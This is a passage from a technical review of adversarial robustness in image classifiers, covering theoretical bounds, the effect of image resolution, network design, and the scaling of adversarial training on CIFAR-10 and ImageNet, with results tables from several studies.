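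Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made a stronger claim, which holds for every possible classifier. They treat an image as a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^d$. They assume that the density of each class is at most some number $U$, where $U = 1$ would mean that the images of a class are spread evenly over the cube. They also assume that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to the class in question. A random image of that class is then either already misclassified or within an L2 distance $\varepsilon$ of an image with a different predicted class, with probability

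$$P \ge 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The key step uses concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional cube, if a set fills at least half of the volume, the points within a short distance of it fill almost all of the volume. The points that the classifier does not assign to the class form such a set. This leaves almost no volume for points deep inside the class's region, and a density of at most $U$ can place only a little probability there.

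For $U = 1$, the bound implies that at most 7 images in a million would be safe at an L2 distance of 1.74, the largest total change allowed on CIFAR-10. At 6.09, the largest on ImageNet, at most one in about $10^{52}$ would be safe. However, an L2 change of 1.74 can move a few values much further than 8 colour steps, so the bound covers many changes that the L-infinity attacker cannot make.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing only the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block, as in the example above. This multiplies every L2 distance between two images by $b$, and the L2 change an attacker needs grows by the same factor. The best possible classifier is exactly as robust per pixel value on the enlarged digits as on the originals, because it can average each block and classify the small image. The averaging argument also holds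 for an L-infinity budget, since the average of changes of at most $\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$.

On this evidence, image complexity limits robustness, but pixel count does not. Complexity enters the bound through $U$, because the images of a simple class are concentrated in a small part of the cube, where their density is high. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, call the MNIST test inconclusive because the setting is too simple. A larger photograph usually contains detail that a smaller one lacks, whereas enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no detail.

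### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

The bound becomes empty when $U$ is large enough. At a distance of 1.74, a $U$ of about 146,000 is sufficient. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how concentrated the classes of three image datasets are by measuring the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that holds every image of a class. They report the volume as

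$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume})}{d},$$

so a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller box. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32×32 and 2.91 at 96×96. On photographs of food it rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and on AI-generated pictures from 1.28 to 2.70.

At 32×32, a $\lambda$ of 0.80 means a volume of about $10^{-1067}$, so the density must reach at least $10^{1067}$ somewhere. At that density, the bound is informative only if the attacker may change pixel values by about half of their full range. Higher resolution weakens the theory further because $\lambda$ increases.

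The estimate at small sizes is less certain than such numbers make it look. Measuring a volume in $d$ dimensions takes more than $d$ images, and the datasets have only a few hundred to a few thousand per class. The researchers therefore made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The average side of the box for the seeds was 0.45 at 32×32, so the box would fill the cube if real images varied a little more than twice as much in every direction as these altered copies. At 96×96 the average side was about 0.05, and real images would have to vary 18 times as much to fill the cube.

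Pal, Sulam and Vidal earlier proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume. These datasets appear to meet that condition, but meeting it does not guarantee a robust classifier, because the classes must also be far enough apart. The theory therefore does not show whether larger images are harder to defend.

### Networks trained at four resolutions

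Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested the effect of resolution directly by shrinking the same images to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400, which kept the classes and scenes the same. The datasets were VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

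The experiment covered 192 models, 16 for each dataset at each resolution. These 16 models combined four network designs with four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the image before classification, JPEG compression and a denoising network. A PGD attack with effectively no size limit then searched for the smallest change that fooled each model. The result recorded for each model was the mean squared change enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

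The table shows the result for the most robust of the 16 models at each resolution. The first number is the root mean square change per value, in colour steps, and the second is the total L2 change.

| Dataset | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 2.2 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 / 2.0 | 3.1 / 2.7 | 2.4 / 4.1 | 1.9 / 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 / 0.9 | 1.6 / 1.4 | 0.6 / 1.1 | 0.5 / 1.3 |

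The change an attacker needed to make to each value shrank with every increase in image size. Going from 64×64 to 400×400 reduced it by a factor of 2.4 on Food-30, 3.9 on VegSeed and 4.7 on ResynthDB. The total change needed, however, was larger at 400×400 than at 64×64 on all three datasets. If vulnerability had grown with $\sqrt d$, as in the analysis of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25, more than was measured on any of the datasets, and the total would have stayed the same.

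If these trends held from CIFAR-sized to ImageNet-sized images, an ImageNet budget that does the same damage as 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would be between 1.6/255 and 3.2/255, so the standard 4/255 would be slightly too large. This is a rough extrapolation from L2 attacks on other images, and the best model at one resolution often had a different design from the best at the next. The effect was weakest on Food-30, which gives the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust model there at all four resolutions.

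One of the four designs keeps the network's input size fixed. It resizes every image to 224×224, then classifies it using a frozen image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. On Food-30, the change needed to fool the ordinarily trained version still fell from 0.5 to 0.2 colour steps per value as the original image grew from 64×64 to 400×400. A change made to a 64×64 image becomes a smooth pattern when the image is enlarged, while an attacker on a larger image can also use fine patterns. This may be part of the reason larger images are easier to attack.

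These networks are much weaker than the top models on RobustBench. The adversarial training used the smallest change that fooled the model instead of a fixed budget, and the training sets were small, with 240 images per class for VegSeed. The researchers also did not run AutoAttack. The small-image models also had lower clean accuracy, so at very small budgets the high-resolution models could still classify more images correctly overall.

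The same study compared attacks that push an image into one particular wrong class with attacks that may end in any wrong class. Averaged over the target classes, the targeted attacks needed a mean squared change 2.2 to 3.9 times as large, which is only 1.5 to 2 times as large per value. The hardest target class needed a change at most 2.5 times as large per value. The absolute difference in the size of the change shrank as resolution rose. An attacker on a large image can therefore reach many wrong classes with changes of similar size, so one more class helps the attacker little.

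### The dimension of the region assigned to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the relevant dimension is a property of the network, not of the image. For each class, they consider the region of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9, or 0.8 in the ImageNet experiments. They sample from this region by starting with an image of random noise and following the gradient that raises the probability of the class until it reaches the threshold.

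They estimate the dimension of the region from how the samples vary. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ are the variances along the main directions of variation, the estimate is

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

This measure of dimension equals 1 if all the samples lie along a line and equals the full input dimension if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Real photographs of a single class had a dimension of about 10 on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on ImageNet.

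A simple model shows why a high dimension would help an attacker. Suppose that the region is an ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions inside a space with $d$ dimensions. Two independent random points in the cube differ by a squared distance of 1/6 per direction on average. The ellipsoid can follow a random point along its own $k$ directions, at least if it is wide enough, but not along the other $d-k$. The expected squared distance from a random point to the region is therefore about

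$$\frac{d-k}{6} + \max\!\left(0,\ \sqrt{\frac{k}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. For CIFAR-sized images and the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose, this falls from about 500 for a region of low dimension to about 50 for one that has all 3,072 dimensions.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust networks had regions of lower dimension that lay further from random images. The most robust network's region had about 250 dimensions, a twelfth as many as the ordinary network's but still about 25 times as many as real photographs have. The same trend appeared in the nine classes tested on RobustBench's ImageNet models with at least 70% clean accuracy. If the argument is right, a larger image allows the region to have more dimensions, but training determines how many it has. Adversarial training could then reduce the disadvantage of large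 images.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the samples are drawn. An ordinary network assigns a noise image to any chosen class after a tiny change to the image, so the samples are still nearly pure noise. A million images of pure noise at CIFAR size would give an estimate of about 3,060 by the same formula. The high dimension of an ordinary network's regions therefore partly reflects how little change it takes to fool the network. The correlation doesn't establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

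### Convolutional stems and higher test resolution

Singh and colleagues studied how a network should take in an ImageNet-sized image. A vision transformer normally turns each 16×16 patch of 768 values into one list of features in a single step. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, does the same with 4×4 patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, a few layers of small overlapping filters, with each layer halving the width and height. The stem has four layers in the transformer and two in the smallest ConvNeXt. The change increases the number of weights in the small networks by 0.1% to 3.3%.

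The table shows three small networks after 300 epochs of adversarial training at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Isotropic ConvNeXt combines a transformer's layout with convolutions. The last two columns are for attacks not used in training. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all values.

| Network | First step | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
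| ConvNeXt-T | patches | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional stem | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patches | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional stem | 70.2 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
| ViT-S | patches | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | convolutional stem | 72.5 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

The stem added 1 to 4 points against the attack used in training and 10 to 13 points against the other two. Singh and colleagues do not settle why it helps so much against unseen attacks.

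The rest of the training recipe mattered more for L-infinity attacks. The ConvNeXt-T with the stem had 37.6% robust accuracy when trained from random weights for 50 epochs with only random cropping. Starting from the weights of a network trained normally on ImageNet raised this to 42.2%, heavier distortion of the training images raised it to 47.5%, and extending adversarial training to 300 epochs raised it to 49.5%. Starting weights from the larger ImageNet-21k dataset changed the results by less than half a point. The better recipe added about 12 points without changing the image size or the budget, so the low ImageNet scores of earlier years were due in large part to poor training.

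Singh and colleagues then changed the image size only at test time. They tested a large ConvNeXt, trained on 224×224 images, on the same photographs at other resolutions. The attacker could still change each pixel value by the same amount, so a larger image gave the attacker more values to change.

| Budget | 192×192 | 224×224 | 256×256 | 288×288 | 320×320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
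| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

Robust accuracy rose with resolution up to 256×256 or 288×288 at every attack budget. In a separate test, all eight networks also did best at one of these two sizes, gaining 0.2 to 2.2 points. The extra detail evidently helped the network more than the extra pixel values helped the attacker, except at the largest budget, where accuracy at 288×288 and 320×320 fell below the 224×224 level.

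These figures can be used to check the $\sqrt d$ rule on a well-trained robust network. Going from 224×224 to 320×320 multiplies $\sqrt d$ by 1.43. If the damage grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, a budget of 4/255 at 320×320 would do about as much damage as 5.7/255 at 224×224, leaving about 46% robust accuracy. The network's robust accuracy was 56.6%, half a point higher than at 224×224, and its retention at 4/255 fell only from 74% to 73%.

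The test covers a much narrower range of image sizes than the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, and it does not show the effect of training at the higher resolution. Training on larger images also takes more compute. But the test was run on ImageNet itself, with a strongly trained network and AutoAttack, and it gives little support to the idea that a robust network becomes much easier to fool as images get larger.

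For L2 attacks, the result depends on how the budget scales with image size. If the budget stays fixed as the image grows, the attacker can change each value less on average. Singh and colleagues therefore raised the budget in proportion to the image's width, which keeps the average change per value constant but also lets the attacker concentrate more change on a few values. With this scaling, networks with convolutional stems kept nearly the same robust accuracy even at much higher resolutions.

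### ImageNet and CIFAR at equal budgets

Comparing datasets at the same budget per value removes the advantage that ImageNet scores get from the halved budget. Huang and colleagues tested their networks at 2/255 as well as at the standard budgets. The two networks below are ViT-B transformers trained with added synthetic images. The CIFAR-10 network, from Wu and colleagues, cuts images into 2×2 patches, and the ImageNet network uses 16×16 patches.

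| ViT-B | Training budget | Clean | Robust at 2/255 | Retention at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.35 | 91.10 | 97% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 74.67 | 65.65 | 88% |

The gap in robust accuracy is 25.5 points, and the gap on unaltered images is already 19.7. The two ways of splitting the gap used earlier for the leaderboard scores attribute 68% to 75% of it to lower clean accuracy and the remaining 6 to 8 points to ImageNet's lower retention. Image size could explain at most those 6 to 8 points, unless larger images also make adversarial training reduce clean accuracy more.

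The different training budgets bias this comparison. The 2/255 attack budget is a quarter of what the CIFAR-10 network was trained for and half of what the ImageNet network was trained for. A network trained for a larger budget usually keeps more of its correct answers at a small one, so the 9-point difference in retention is probably too large. Training with a larger budget also tends to lower clean accuracy, so the CIFAR-10 network's lead on unaltered images is probably too small.

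Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem for 50 epochs at 4/255, then for 25 more at 8/255, and tested it at the budget used in each stage. On ImageNet, its clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.7%, and its robust accuracy fell from 54.4% at 4/255 to 33.2% at 8/255. Retention dropped from 72% to 46%. ImageNet's retention on the leaderboard is therefore close to CIFAR-10's mostly because its attack budget is smaller.

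They then adapted the 8/255 network to three other datasets by replacing its last layer and continuing adversarial training for 20 epochs with the same attack budget. One of these datasets was Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower at ImageNet's resolution, with fewer images per class than CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Clean / robust at 8/255 | Retention |
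|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 93.55 / 58.17 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 74.83 / 34.24 | 46% |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 224×224 | 83.98 / 54.77 | 65% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 224×224 | 71.7 / 33.2 | 46% |

Image size does not predict how the datasets rank by retention, the share of its correct answers that a network keeps under attack. The network's retention was higher on Flowers-102 than on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker had 49 times as many values to change and a total budget 7 times as large. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had almost the same clean accuracy, robust accuracy and retention, despite their different image sizes. A smaller ConvNeXt-T, put through the same steps, had retentions of 60% on CIFAR-10, 45% on CIFAR-100, 63% on Flowers-102 and 43% on ImageNet.

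The comparison favours Flowers-102 in one respect, because the network had already learned robust features from photographs of the same size but had to adapt to the tiny CIFAR images. Singh and colleagues expect that better tuning would raise the CIFAR scores, and their CIFAR-10 result is 15 points below the best RobustBench entry. The match between CIFAR-100 and ImageNet could also be a coincidence. ImageNet has ten times as many classes, which should lower its score, but more than twice as many images per class, which should raise it. These differences could hide an effect of image size. Training the same network on ImageNet at 32×32 and at 224×224, with the same attack budget, would isolate that effect.

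## The case that adversarial training was too small in scale

Adversarial training takes so much computation, especially on large images, that researchers may have used networks that were too small and trained them too little on the harder datasets. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that the largest adversarially trained networks before 2024 had about 200 million weights, while ordinary vision models had grown to 22 billion. If small scale explains the low robust accuracy, larger networks, more images and longer training should raise it.

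### The cost of a training run

Each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass to the one that updates the weights. For a network that does the same amount of work on every pixel, the cost of a run is therefore roughly

$$\text{pixel-passes} = \text{images seen} \times \text{pixels per image} \times (\text{PGD steps} + 1).$$

An image that the network sees ten times counts ten times. The largest CIFAR-10 run of Wang and colleagues, with 50 million synthetic images, lasted 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images and used 10 PGD steps. The network saw 100 million images of 1,024 pixels each, which gives

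$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 11 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}.$$

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* introduced AdvXL, the framework used for the largest adversarial training run on ImageNet. The run trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion weights, in three stages.

| Stage | Images seen | Image size | PGD steps | Pixel-passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.12 billion | 84×84 | 2 | 1.08 × 10¹⁴ |
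| 2 | 38.4 million | 224×224 | 3 | 0.08 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 6.4 million | 336×336 | 3 | 0.03 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total | | | | 1.19 × 10¹⁴ |

That is 106 times the cost of the CIFAR-10 run, before counting the size of the network.

The formula is only approximate: it implies that a training step with a 10-step attack takes 11 times as much compute as an ordinary one, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 9 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The figure is probably lower because an attack step needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights.

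A larger error comes from assuming that all networks do the same amount of computation per pixel. ViT-g has about four times as many weights as WideResNet-70-16, the CIFAR-10 network, but it does much less computation per pixel because it treats each 14×14 patch as a single unit, while a convolutional network applies its filters at many positions across the image.

Counting arithmetic operations corrects for this. The AdvXL researchers report 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations for the ViT-g run. Bartoldson and colleagues' rule of 7,822 operations per weight per image gives 2.1 × 10²⁰ for the CIFAR-10 run. Their rule includes the backward pass and counts each multiplication and addition separately, whereas the AdvXL figures appear to leave out the backward pass and count a multiplication and addition together as one operation. Counted the AdvXL way, the CIFAR-10 run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the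 ViT-g run took about 15 times as many.

By the same count, Swin-L, the most robust earlier ImageNet model in the AdvXL comparison, took 5.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. It scored 59.6% on ImageNet with about the same computation that brought CIFAR-10 to 70.69%, so an absolute shortage of computation doesn't explain the lower ImageNet scores. The scale explanation holds only if a harder dataset needs more computation than CIFAR-10 to reach the same robustness.

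### Early adversarial training on ImageNet

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) was the first paper to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. The training ran on 50 machines, and half of the images in each batch were replaced with versions altered by a one-step attack. The network classified 77.6% of clean test images correctly, and 74.0% under a one-step attack with a budget of 4/255. But a multi-step attack with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 7.5%, compared with 5.5% for an ordinarily trained network. Training on multi-step attacks took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that robustness to such attacks might need much larger networks.

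Two years later, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) scaled multi-step PGD training to ImageNet, using 53 GPUs for about six days. The method added a penalty for differences between the network's class scores on an image and on its altered version. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, four times the current standard, the paper reported 27.9% accuracy against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class, compared with 3.9% for PGD training without the penalty.

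The claim did not hold up under a stronger attack. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD on the released model for up to 1,000 steps, whereas Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but said their own figures came from different models, which they had not released.

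Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, rebuilt the method and found what had gone wrong. With settings close to the original ones, their network had 38.1% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 2.1% under a 2,000-step attack. They then changed the settings one at a time, and only the number of PGD steps during training mattered much. Raising it from 10 to 30 increased accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 19.7 points, to 23.0%.

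Even so, the penalty was unnecessary. Without it, a 152-layer network that Xie and Yuille trained only on altered images reached 39.2%. Mixing in unaltered images lowered robustness. They traced this to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from the whole batch. The two kinds of image produce different statistics, so a mixed batch gives the layer values that fit neither. Keeping separate statistics for each kind recovered nearly all of the lost robustness.

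Xie and Yuille also tested whether the networks were too small. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of accuracy under ordinary training. Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers, where clean accuracy was 6.1 points higher than at 152. Adversarial training therefore seems to benefit more from a larger network than ordinary training does. The robust accuracy scores are for a 16/255 budget and attacks aimed at a random wrong class, so they are not comparable with AutoAttack scores at 4/255.

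These experiments were already very large by the pixel-pass formula. With 110 epochs and 30 attack steps, and assuming 224×224 images, one run comes to about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ pixel-passes, nearly twice the total for AdvXL's ViT-g, though on a much smaller network. Most of that computation went into attack steps that added little robustness. When Xie and Yuille trained only on altered images, cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 reduced the computation per update about fivefold and lowered robust accuracy by only 3.3 points.

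### AdvXL's two stages

AdvXL is based on the same observation, that much of the computation in adversarial training is wasted. It pre-trains for a long time on small images with a weak attack, then fine-tunes briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. In the default version, the network sees 256 million images at 112×112 with one PGD step, then far fewer at 224×224 with three steps. Each pre-training image has a quarter of the pixels and needs two passes instead of four, so it takes an eighth as much computation as a fine-tuning image.

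The researchers tested each choice on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer that cuts images into patches of 16×16 pixels. The first comparison changes only how they shrank the pre-training images. Masking drops some of the patches, either at random or by keeping only one large block. The robust accuracies here are for 20-step PGD, which usually gives somewhat higher scores than AutoAttack.

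| Pre-training images | Relative compute | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224×224 | 1.0 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| Resized to 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Resized to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| Resized to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| Block masking, 75% dropped | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Random masking, 75% dropped | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Cutting the compute for adversarial training to a quarter lowers robust accuracy by 2 points if the images are shrunk, and by 5 to 8 points if parts of them are masked instead. Shrinking probably works better because a smaller image still shows the whole object.

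The next comparison varies the number of attack steps in each stage.

| PGD steps, pre-training | PGD steps, fine-tuning | Clean | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1 | 52.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0 | 50.6 |

Using more steps in pre-training doubled the compute but did not change robust accuracy. In fine-tuning, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.

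Fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of the network pre-trained at 112×112 from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using the same computation for more pre-training instead gave much worse results. One-step training had failed for Kurakin and colleagues in 2016, so one-step pre-training evidently works here because of the short final stage with a stronger attack.

### Captions as labels

Small images and weak attacks make it affordable to train on billions of pictures, but pictures from the web have no class labels. They do have captions. AdvXL therefore uses the text half of a CLIP model, which turns a caption into a list of numbers, and trains the image network to produce a matching list. If $h^I_i$ is the list for image $i$, $h^T_j$ the list for caption $j$ in the same batch, and $\tau$ a scaling constant that the network also learns, half of the loss for an image is

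$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(h^I_i\cdot h^T_i/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(h^I_i\cdot h^T_j/\tau\right)}.$$

Half of the loss is small when the image matches its own caption much better than it matches the others. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions. During training, the attacker changes the image to raise this loss, and the network learns to keep the match despite the change.

The text encoder stays frozen, so each caption keeps the same embedding, which serves as a kind of label. The encoder's size made almost no difference, with robust accuracy at 62.2% or 62.3% for all three sizes tested.

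### Model size, data and schedule

The researchers next scaled up the network, the set of training images and the length of training. The tables below give compute in units of 10¹⁹ operations and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The first shows results for scaling the network alone, with 256 million pre-training images drawn from ImageNet.

| Network | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
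| ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |

The step from ViT-B to ViT-L added 2.2 points. The step to ViT-H, for more than three times the compute, added only 0.2.

In the second table, the model is still ViT-L/16 and the number of images seen is the same, but the images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that contains ImageNet. It has about 13 million images in 19,000 classes.

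| Training set | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.28 million images) | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-21K | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |

More varied images added 1.4 points at no extra cost. The third table keeps the network and the larger collection, but trains for longer.

| Pre-training images seen | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
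| 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |

Longer training added 2.2 points on the larger collection. On ImageNet alone, the researchers had found that longer training brought diminishing gains.

The gains from scaling the model, the dataset and the training schedule therefore depend on one another. With the larger dataset and longer schedule, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 2.2 points instead of 0.2. The last runs increase all three and add web images from LAION-400M, which has 400 million captioned images, and DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion.

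| Network and added data | Pre-training images seen | Compute | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16, LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14, DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

With training on ImageNet alone, an elevenfold increase in compute, from ViT-B to ViT-H, raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With web images, a 23-fold increase over the ViT-L baseline raised it by 13.5 points. No run with web images changes only the images or only the schedule, so the separate effect of web data is unknown. But without new images, more compute could clearly do little to improve robust accuracy on ImageNet.

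Scale also changed which design was best. On ImageNet alone, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16, 54.2% to 52.5%. With LAION-400M, ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L, 62.2% to 58.5%. Small-scale comparisons of network designs may therefore not hold for large runs.

### The 71% ImageNet model

For the final models, the researchers added the third stage, at 336×336, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images. The last two columns are for attacks not used in training.

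| Network | Compute | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, earlier best | 5.3 | 78.9 | 59.6 | not given | not given |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | 39.6 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 63.4 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The best earlier scores against the two unseen attacks were 56.2% and 33.8%, from a convolutional network by Singh and colleagues, so the gains against those attacks were even larger than against the attack used in training.

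ViT-g retains 85% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 76% for the best ImageNet entry on RobustBench and 79% for the best CIFAR-10 entry. Higher retention accounts for about 60% to 65% of its lead in robust accuracy over the ImageNet entry, and higher clean accuracy accounts for the rest. The CIFAR-10 figure is not directly comparable because it is for twice the perturbation budget.

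The run would have needed too much compute without the savings in the first stage. The researchers estimate that using full resolution and strong attacks for all 5.12 billion images would have taken about 20 times as much compute, which agrees with the pixel-pass formula at 336×336.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* does not state the test resolution of its final models, which was probably 336×336, the size used in the last stage of training. The resolution hardly matters here, because larger test images added at most about 2 points for Singh and colleagues, and the gain over Swin-L is 11.4 points.

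No ImageNet entry on RobustBench comes close to 71%, so its organisers have apparently not rerun this evaluation. The AdvXL weights for both networks and the evaluation scripts are public, so others can check the score.

### Scaling on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, scaling has brought much smaller gains. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack, of which the main one is

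$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E',$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, $B'$ and $E'$ depend on image quality, and the other letters are constants. According to their fits, earlier groups had used networks that were too large and too few images. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point more than the 267-million-weight network of Wang and colleagues, for the same computation. Their largest run, with 500 million images and, by their rule, about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, reached 73.71%, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench. About seven times the computation had therefore bought another 2 points.

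$E'$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. Under the formula, the ceiling on robust accuracy with perfect synthetic images is near 90%, and reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs at the time. To see where the ceiling came from, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. The attack had changed 727 of the images so much that people no longer reliably saw the original class, and in 39% of those, most people saw the same wrong class as the network.

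Three colleagues are a small sample, and the two estimates may match partly by luck, but the result still matters for the harder datasets. If a change of 8/255 can make a horse look like something else to people, it can presumably make a maple look like an oak more easily, so the ceiling on CIFAR-100 may be lower. Nobody has measured that ceiling; Bartoldson and colleagues worked only on CIFAR-10 and leave other datasets to future research.

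*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from a set of adversarially trained models. Larger networks were more robust, but by less than their extra computation would suggest. The paper argues that the field should look for something other than more computation.

### Model size and data size in 36 models

AdvXL's results suggest that a larger network needs more images. A different kind of evidence seems to show that robustness depends almost entirely on the network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 published image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included random colour changes, geometric shapes laid over the picture, pasted objects, noise and blur, and drawings in place of photographs. They measured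 the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after the attack.

Taken separately, ten times as many training images went with a success rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times as many weights with one 13.4 points lower. But large networks usually also have large training sets, and the correlation in this sample was 0.59. Fitting both at once gave

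$$\text{success rate} = -0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{weights}) + 137.67.$$

Increasing the number of images from 1.2 million to 22 billion lowers the success rate by only 2 points, while increasing the number of weights from 20 million to 2.9 billion lowers it by 27 points.

This formula is weak evidence about RobustBench scores. None of the 36 models had adversarial training, and networks without it typically score about 0% under AutoAttack regardless of size. The attacks had no size limit and did not use the network's gradients, so they tested whether a network handles unusual images, not whether it resists a search for its weakest point. Zimmerli and colleagues recommend repeating the work with gradient attacks.

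The formula also adds the two effects, so it can't describe what the AdvXL runs showed, which is that a bigger network helps only when there are more training images. Data quality is a further complication. DINOv2, a family of models trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate of all, lower even than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

### Whether the gains came from computation or from data

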